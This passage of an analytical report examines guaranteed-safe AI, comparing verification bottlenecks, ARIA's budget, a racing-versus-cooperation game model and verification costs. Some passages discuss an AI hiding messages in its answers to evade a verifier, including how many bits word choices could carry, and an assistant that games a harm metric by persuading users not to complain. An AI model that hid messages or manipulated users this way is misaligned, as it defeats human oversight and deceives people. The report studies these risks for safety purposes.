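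Designers can also sometimes avoid a difficult specification. Nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but designers can specify that a self-driving car must not hit one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system in such cases. The proof then has to allow for the camera's mistakes, so some of the difficulty moves into the world model.

The last candidate is adoption. ARIA points out that the value of a proof depends on who is "willing to act on it". Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware to assure regulators that a proof belongs to a particular machine. These would help, but regulators would have to trust them too. Hatfield-Dodds raises a commercial problem. He doubts that hand-designed software can outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Adoption limits how many people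 a guarantee protects, but it doesn't limit what a team can guarantee.

### Three systems with different bottlenecks

These positions conflict less once they refer to particular systems.

| System | What fails first | Would much cheaper proofs help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | Coverage: some code and some requirements have no proof | Yes, a great deal |
| Power-grid controller | The method of proof, followed by the model of rare disturbances | Only if AI also finds better certificates or ways to divide the grid |
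| General assistant | The specification | Hardly at all |

A **cryptographic library** has a fairly simple world model, and published standards supply much of its specification. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that verification missed in two Cryspen libraries containing verified code. Nine were in code that nobody had verified. In one, two versions of the code ordered the bytes of a number differently, which caused decryption failures in the messaging service Signal. In another, a counter overflowed, so the software could reuse a number that it must use only once.

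Cryspen replied that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, responded with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), whose title uses another name for Cryspen. By April, the company had counted 16 vulnerabilities across six projects, including wrong specifications, false proofs and unsound axioms (*The Verification Facade*, 2026). The two companies are in an open dispute, and a list of bugs doesn't show how common bugs are. Cryspen reports only "several" bugs in HACL* over nine years of use.

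The verified zip library whose tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime shows the same pattern. Its main theorem states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. kirancodes.me describes a weekend-long attack on the library by a Claude agent. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a way to make the library stop working. jmason.ie (2026) quotes kirancodes.me as attributing this problem to a missing specification. The theorem covers only files that the library compressed itself, but an attacker can send it any file.

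In this domain, proofs work well where they exist, and most failures occur just outside what they cover. Proof search that takes little effort directly helps with the nine vulnerabilities in unverified code, because a team can now verify the wrappers it used to leave out. It helps less with a requirement that nobody thought to write down.

A first specification for an AI power-grid controller is fairly easy to write, because grid operators already work to numerical limits on voltage and frequency. The physics is also well understood, which is why Ammann considers grids a good fit. But even with a perfect simulator of the grid, a team would struggle to prove anything about the controller, because methods that cover every state can handle only about four to seven dimensions and a national grid has thousands of variables. ARIA says that directly proving a neural network keeps a grid stable may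 be infeasible, and hopes that learned certificates will work instead.

The problem is the lack of a good method for dividing the grid into loosely connected regions, so an AI prover that is 100 times cheaper would make little difference unless it also found one.

The model would probably be the next bottleneck. Ammann said in the podcast that no domain is isolated, and that a model has to treat the outside connections it leaves out as uncertainty. For a grid, these include storms, fuel deliveries and millions of people charging their cars. If the model allows for too little uncertainty, the guarantee is false, and if it allows for too much, the controller can meet the specification only by keeping expensive power stations in reserve. This ranking is less certain than the one for cryptography because no verified AI controller seems to be running a grid yet, so there are no failures to learn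 from.

Suppose a general assistant must never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that this requirement is hard to formalise because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on who follows it and what else happens. The specification therefore needs a very detailed world model. The requirement could instead forbid advice that the assistant *believes* to be harmful, but that would take a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

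A simpler substitute can fail when an AI optimises for it. For example, if the rule is that users rarely report harm, a persuasive assistant could satisfy it by talking them out of complaining. Economists call this Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

To stop a dangerous AI from hiding messages in its answers, Ammann proposes that the verifier require proof that each answer is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. If 1,024 answers were acceptable, its choice could convey ten bits. The proposal could work for a mathematical problem with a single solution, but ordinary advice can be worded in many acceptable ways. With just two acceptable choices for each of 200 words, the AI could hide 200 bits.

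Ammann herself says the approach isn't promising for chatbots. A reader of her reply asked how anyone could build a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology. Nobody has a good answer yet, and faster proof search won't provide one.

### Whether AI can relieve the new bottleneck

When proofs are easier to produce, more code is worth verifying, so in software, missing requirements and the points where verified code meets everything else increasingly limit progress. In physical systems, easier proofs can also partly make up for a poor model, because a team can try to cover a wide range of possible behaviour instead of measuring it precisely.

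Ammann expected AI to help with models and specifications too. An assistant could suggest parts of a model, propose edits and produce surprising cases that reveal a mistake. She cited early research on AI-written models and rapid progress on mathematical benchmarks as evidence that such abilities were coming. Success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. But that benchmark measures proving. AI has since improved enormously at proving, though the models and specifications it writes still often contain errors.

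An AI can draft world models, specifications and proofs quickly, but it can learn from its mistakes most easily in proofs. It can use a proof checker to find out within seconds whether a step is valid, and it can do this millions of times. A world model has to be tested against reality, and it may take years of observation to show that its errors are rare. A specification has to be reviewed by people, who tire, disagree and approve things they haven't understood.

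In the invented project, suppose AI also cuts the 15 days of drafting to 1.5. The total falls to 0.6 + 1.5 + 25 = 27.1 days, and testing, auditing and approval make up 92% of it. AI can shorten some of this remaining work too. The weekend attack on the zip library was an audit, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find one of the errors in Lean's kernel. But such searches, like any testing, can miss faults. Ammann also doesn't want AI to do all the modelling, because its mistakes or deceptions would then enter the trust base. Some human work therefore remains by design, and it will probably limit progress in physical systems even if AI keeps improving.

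### Guarantees for part of the problem

Proponents don't have to solve the hardest part first. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that partial successes could plausibly come quickly and would be useful even if the more ambitious plans fail. They suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a permitted place, and DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens.

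A narrower guarantee for the DNA synthesiser could avoid the bottleneck. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving DNA safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, answered that a biosafety board could approve a list of safe sequences, and the machine would only have to refuse everything else. The proof would then have to show that the machine compares sequences correctly and resists tampering. The board could still approve something dangerous, and researchers would have to wait for permission to make anything new, but the machine would stop an AI or a terrorist from ordering an unlisted virus.

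Goldhaber calls his version of this an "oil spot strategy". Developers would start in areas where models and specifications are manageable, such as software and physical infrastructure, and spread outwards as the tools improve. Each success would leave human and AI attackers with fewer targets.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds accused advocates of changing the subject, from well-understood, closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible to powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The accusation is fair, since a verified SSH server is little evidence about whether an assistant will manipulate its users. But he went too far in adding that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if it really had a guarantee. The guarantee depends on the world model, and operators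 need monitoring to find out if that model stops being true.

Others in the same discussion disagreed about whether securing software counts as AI safety. The best argument that it does is that AI companies can't keep a dangerous model under control if a hostile government can steal a copy. Verified software would make that theft harder, even if no one ever manages to specify what counts as harm.

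Partial guarantees can mislead users about what has been proved, which is the main subject of Kobeissi's paper. Every verified system has some code that proofs cover and some that people simply trust, and users may not know which is which. Somebody who reads that a library is "formally verified" may reasonably assume that this includes the code that failed in Signal. Suppliers could reduce the risk by listing, next to each guarantee, the components and requirements it leaves out.

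## What it would cost and how long it would take

Proofs are the only part of the agenda with a long enough record to show what the work costs. The published figures for the rest are *budgets* (money a funder has set aside), *forecasts* (someone's view of what will happen) and *modelling assumptions* (numbers someone puts into a calculation to see what follows).

| Figure | Kind | What it covers |
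|---|---|---|
| £59m | Budget | ARIA's whole programme, from mid-2024 to the end of 2027 |
| Up to £200,000 every eight weeks | Budget | Computing for one of ARIA's cybersecurity teams |
| Less than the Large Hadron Collider | Forecast | The world model for Dalrymple's full plan |
| 2029 | Best-case target | The start of an international consortium |
| About 60 years | Forecast | The same world model, according to a sceptical reader |
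| 3–10 years | Forecast | New approaches to AI safety from ARIA's research |
| 30, 13 and 10 years | Modelling assumptions | The time until guaranteed-safe AI could end the period of greatest danger |

### What £59m pays for

ARIA's £59m comes to about £17m a year. Its funding calls show roughly how it planned to divide the money. The first call offered £3.5m for theory (ARIA, 2024), and a notice for applicants lists £14.2m for the platform and its interfaces (Innovate UK Business Connect, *ARIA*).

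| Part of the programme | Original calls | After the changes of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling: theory | £3.5m | £3.5m |
| Tooling: platform and interfaces | £14.2m | £14.2m |
| Tooling: money from the cancelled award | – | £18m |
| Machine learning | £19m | £1m |
| Applications: physical systems | £13.8m | £5.4m |
| Applications: cybersecurity | – | £20m |
| Total | £50.5m | £62.1m |

The second total is more than £59m, even without the teams that study law and public deliberation. These are the sums ARIA announced, and it may have spent less than planned on some parts. Still, tooling's share of the announced money has clearly grown, from about a third to more than half.

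If the first funding call covered all 22 theory projects, each received about £160,000 on average, which might pay for only one or two researchers for a year.

The cybersecurity teams get far more. ARIA's call allowed for up to six blue teams and one red team, but according to its programme page, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects. At £2.5m each, these would use the whole £20m.

### The forecasts of 2023

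According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple agreed that the world model for his full plan would be one of humanity's most significant science projects, but believed it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. The collider cost several billion dollars, so ARIA's budget is at most a few per cent of that. The comparison covers only the world model and is an upper limit with no calculation behind it.

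The cost of one part of the work can be roughly estimated. Kolly and Segerie mention extracting knowledge from two million scientific papers, only a handful of which would contain crucial information. If AI did the extracting and an expert spent an hour checking the result for each paper, the checking would take about 1,100 person-years. At £200,000 per person-year, including overheads, it would cost about £220m, well below the price of the collider.

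The checking would only show that the model matched the papers. Somebody would still have to join the parts, test them against reality and make the result fast enough to train an AI on. One reviewer of the plan found it "very implausible" that a good enough simulation would be as easy to make as the collider, particularly because of the computing it would need. The reviewer's view seems the better guess for a model of the whole world, but the comparison is irrelevant to a model of a single vaccine store or power station.

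The last date in the 2023 roadmap is 2029, for setting up the consortium that would build the system. The roadmap gives no date for finishing it. One commenter thought that building a simulation of the world would take closer to 60 years than 6. Another reader replied that the world model would be a very coarse projection of the world rather than a simulation, and a third suggested accepting a less precise model and perhaps 80% confidence in the result.

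Nobody in that exchange offered a calculation. They were also imagining different products, and the level of detail could easily change the amount of work tenfold. The estimates of 6 and 60 years can't be compared without a stated level of detail and strength of guarantee for each.

### Where the 30, 13 and 10 years come from

According to a graph in ARIA's 2024 thesis, people at the time believed that guaranteed-safe AI needed 30 more years of research. After a successful programme they would believe it needed 13, and the actual figure would be 10. The graph also shows that cooperation between rivals becomes rational only if the research takes less than 15 years.

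The graph comes from a simple game with two players, such as two companies or two countries. Each player either commits to using superhuman AI only with quantitative safety guarantees, or races ahead without them. The main assumptions are:

- Racing ends in a catastrophic accident half the time, and an accident is worth nothing to anybody.
- A player who races against a cautious opponent almost always wins.
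- Until the research is finished, cautious players get only a small share of the economic value of unconstrained AI. Afterwards they get all of it.
- Money loses 5.33% of its value for each year that people have to wait for it. This was the US federal funds rate when ARIA wrote the thesis.

Let T be the number of years of research and s the share of the value that cautious players get in the meantime. If γ is 1/1.0533, the share of the total value that they keep is

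γᵀ + s(1 − γᵀ)

The first term is the value of everything after year T, in today's money. When T is ten years, γᵀ is about 0.595. With s at 16.9%, as in ARIA's appendix, the result is 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405, or about 66%, the same figure ARIA gives.

A player who breaks the agreement and races gets everything half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 50%. Cooperation is therefore stable if being cautious preserves more than about 50% of the value and each player trusts the other to be cautious too.

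| Point on the graph | Years of research | Share of value in the meantime | Share of total value kept | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Both players prefer to race |
| Belief after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% | Cooperation is rational |
| Assumed reality after a successful programme | 10 | 20% | 68% | Cooperation is rational |

With a share of 5% in the meantime, the total falls to 50% after 14.4 years, which explains the limit of 15. The limit therefore depends on the assumptions about accidents and interest rates, and has nothing to do with how hard the research is. Changing one assumption at a time moves it a long way:

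| Assumption | Longest research time at which cooperation is rational |
|---|---|
| ARIA's main assumptions | 14 years |
| Racing causes an accident 10% of the time | 2 years |
| Racing causes an accident 80% of the time | 36 years |
| Money loses 1% of its value a year | 75 years |

ARIA uses the 1% rate elsewhere in the appendix, for the distant future. At that rate, even the pessimistic 30 years would leave plenty of room for cooperation.

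The 30, 13 and 10 years are inputs to this argument. ARIA doesn't derive them from a list of tasks, a number of researchers or the history of similar projects. Two of them describe what people believe, and the third rests on the assumption that the programme has already succeeded, so quoting "10 years" as ARIA's forecast would be a mistake. The share of value at the 10-year point is also inconsistent: it is 20% on the graph but 16.9% in the appendix.

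The argument still helps identify what a programme would have to show to change the players' minds. One reader of the thesis doubted that 5% of the value would tempt anyone, and thought the plan would also need worldwide enforcement. The game supports part of that worry, because with 14 years of research, the cautious players get almost all of their value after the research ends, so they have to believe the agreement will last that long.

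### What verification costs by hand

Past projects give a more solid basis for an estimate, at least for software. The best known is the operating system kernel seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, estimates that the design, documentation, code and proof took about 25 person-years in total. The kernel had 9,300 lines of code, 8,700 in C and 600 in assembly, but the original proof covered only 7,500 of them because it left out the assembly and startup code. The proof was 200,000 lines long.

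Heiser (2009), one of seL4's developers, breaks the effort down:

- 2 person-years for a first design in the programming language Haskell
- about two and a half months for writing, debugging and testing the first C version
- 10 person-years for frameworks, the general theory and tools that a later project could reuse
- 12 person-years for proving this kernel correct.

He estimated that repeating the verification would take 6 person-years. Building a similar kernel by conventional engineering would take 4 to 6, so an experienced team might need little extra effort for the proof. The forecast came from people who had just finished the work and knew its difficulties.

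The second project is CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into processor instructions. A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correct program. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a proof that CompCert's translation preserves the safety properties proved about the original program. The compiler continued to grow afterwards. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) reports 50,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, and 4 person-years of work. ARIA's 2026 call gives about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years.

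CompCert's size in ordinary lines of code is harder to establish. The personal website andygauge gives a figure of roughly 10,000, which is weak evidence but enough for a rough comparison.

Scaling these projects up to a million lines gives the following:

| Basis | Person-years | Lines covered | Person-years for a million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, all work | 25 | 7,500 | 3,300 |
| seL4, kernel proof only | 12 | 7,500 | 1,600 |
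| seL4, Heiser's estimate for a repeat | 6 | 7,500 | 800 |
| CompCert | 6 | About 10,000 | 600 |

At £200,000 per person-year, verifying a million lines of code would cost between £120m and £660m. That rate is reasonable, since Heiser's figure of $6m for the seL4 work comes to $240,000 per person-year in 2009 money. ARIA's entire budget would buy about 300 person-years, enough for twelve projects like the original seL4. A programme of this size therefore needs AI to make proofs much cheaper.

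### Why a million lines is not 133 kernels

A million lines of code is about 133 times as much as the seL4 proof covered, but the work of verifying it might grow by more or less than that factor.

The work would grow faster than the code if the parts of the system depended on one another. If doubling the size of a system tripled the work, for example, the 6 person-years needed to repeat seL4 would become about 14,000 for a million lines, instead of 800. seL4 and CompCert were also written with a proof in mind, unlike most software.

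The effort would grow more slowly if a team could avoid proving most of the code. In HACMS's quadcopter tests, engineers verified the barrier around an untrusted part but not the part itself. If a similar barrier meant that only 20,000 of the million lines needed a proof, the work would take 16 person-years at the repeat rate. The drop from 25 person-years to 6 suggests that reusing frameworks also helps.

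The first question about a large system is how much of it needs a proof, because that choice could change the cost more than any likely fall in the price of labour would.

### What AI changes

The xv6 project is the best recent comparison because it also produced a verified kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents proved 6,657 lines correct in 102 days. If both researchers had worked on it every day, the human effort would be about 0.56 person-years. At that rate, a million lines would take 84 person-years, about a tenth of what Heiser's estimate for repeating seL4 implies. His estimate is the fairest baseline because a repeat of seL4 would start with existing tools, as the agents did.

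For the kernel, the agents wrote about 7,100 lines of Rocq a day. CompCert's developers had averaged about 12,500 lines per person-year by 2011. However, the agents' proofs are much more verbose, with about 109 lines of proofs and definitions for each line of the kernel, compared with about 27 lines of proof per line for seL4.

Computing costs are harder to establish. Kan and colleagues paid a flat subscription, which is a poor guide to what their computing was worth. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA expects each team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computing per eight-week cycle. At that rate, a team would spend about £1.6m over 15 months from a total grant of £2.5–3.5m, so computing could cost as much as the staff.

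Suppose that verifying a system like xv6 takes two of these cycles, at the full £400,000. A million lines is 150 times as much code:

| Cost of a million lines | By hand | With AI, at ARIA's full computing budget | With AI, if computing costs a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | £120m–660m | £17m | £17m |
| Computing | Negligible | £60m | £6m |
| Total | £120m–660m | £77m | £23m |

AI saves proportionally less money than labour, because spending on computing replaces some of the spending on wages. With the full computing budget, AI cuts the cost by a factor of two to nine. These estimates are based on a single project and a budget ceiling, and could easily be several times too high or too low. They also assume that the work grows in proportion to the system's size. If doubling the size tripled the work, the 84 person-years would become about 1,600, and the researchers' experience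 with xv6 suggests that people would have to supply more structure as the system grew.

AI agents reduce the time needed more reliably than the cost, because many of them can work at once. But someone must first divide the system into parts, and nobody knows how long that takes for a million lines of code.

ARIA's projects will soon provide a better figure. Under its call, they run for 10 to 15 months and end by late November 2027. A team of two to four people working for 15 months puts in 2.5 to 5 person-years, enough to verify 30,000 to 60,000 lines at the xv6 rate. A team that verifies much less may have chosen a harder target, so the results should include the hours worked, the computing bill and the number of lines the proof actually covers.

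None of these rates applies to a physical system. A verified controller for a power grid would need a model of the weather and of customers, and a bound on the probability of harm. No project of that kind has been finished, so there is no base rate, and any cost estimate has to be a wide range. The 2024 plan's target of a working example by the end of 2027 was an ambition that was not based on a record of similar work.

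### Costs outside the estimates

**Upkeep** could take more work than the original audits. In the example of a shared library, thirty components each took a month to audit. If product changes meant each component needed a new audit every two years, the library would need 15 months of work a year. Over ten years that is 150 months, five times the work of the first audits. Programs change much faster. Even a small change to xv6 could take the agents several hours of proof repairs, and developers of a million-line system might make hundreds of changes a day.

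ARIA's tooling budget pays for building the software, but who will look after it from 2028 is still unsettled.

**Audits** also become a larger share of the cost as proofs get cheaper. The xv6 theorem depends on about 25,600 lines, made up of a processor model and other definitions. Three people independently reading all of them at 100 lines an hour would need about 770 hours in total. That is more than three-quarters of the time people spent directing the agents, under the generous assumption above. Later projects could reuse the audit of the processor model, which accounts for most of those lines, but would have to audit the definitions for their own system.

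Physical systems add waiting time, such as the months of observation needed for the vaccine store's model. Hiring more engineers doesn't shorten the wait. Observing several stores at once can, but somebody has to build and monitor the extra stores.

**Adoption** may take longest of all. In March 2026, 17 years after Leroy's paper, the CompCert compiler qualified for use with a new computer for ATR 42 and 72 passenger aircraft. For the first time, the makers of critical flight software could count the use of a verified compiler towards their safety certification. The software company AbsInt carried out the qualification with guidance from Airbus, and the project calls it "a huge effort". This is only one case, and aviation is unusually strict, but the hospitals and power companies that ARIA has in mind are cautious too.

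Certification can also cost far more than proof. Heiser compared seL4's $6m with $87m for EAL6, a high level of the international security standard Common Criteria. He meant this as an argument for proofs, and it is a good one if regulators accept them in place of the usual documents and tests. If regulators require both, a proof adds to the supplier's costs.

ARIA's estimate of the benefits depends on adoption in the same way. ARIA values a robust defence against cyberattacks at a trillion pounds a year or more. It starts from a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020, and counts only the 30–40% that doesn't involve tricking people or tampering with suppliers. The world would have to replace most of its vulnerable software to get most of that benefit, but ARIA's £20m pays for only a handful of components.

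The 2023 plan also included a pause in building larger AI models, which could have cost more than everything else in the plan. Kolly and Segerie expected the pause to last longer if the simulation needed a lot of computing, but they did not estimate its cost. ARIA's current programme avoids this cost because it asks nothing of companies, but anyone who returns to the original aim of controlling superhuman AI would have to include it.
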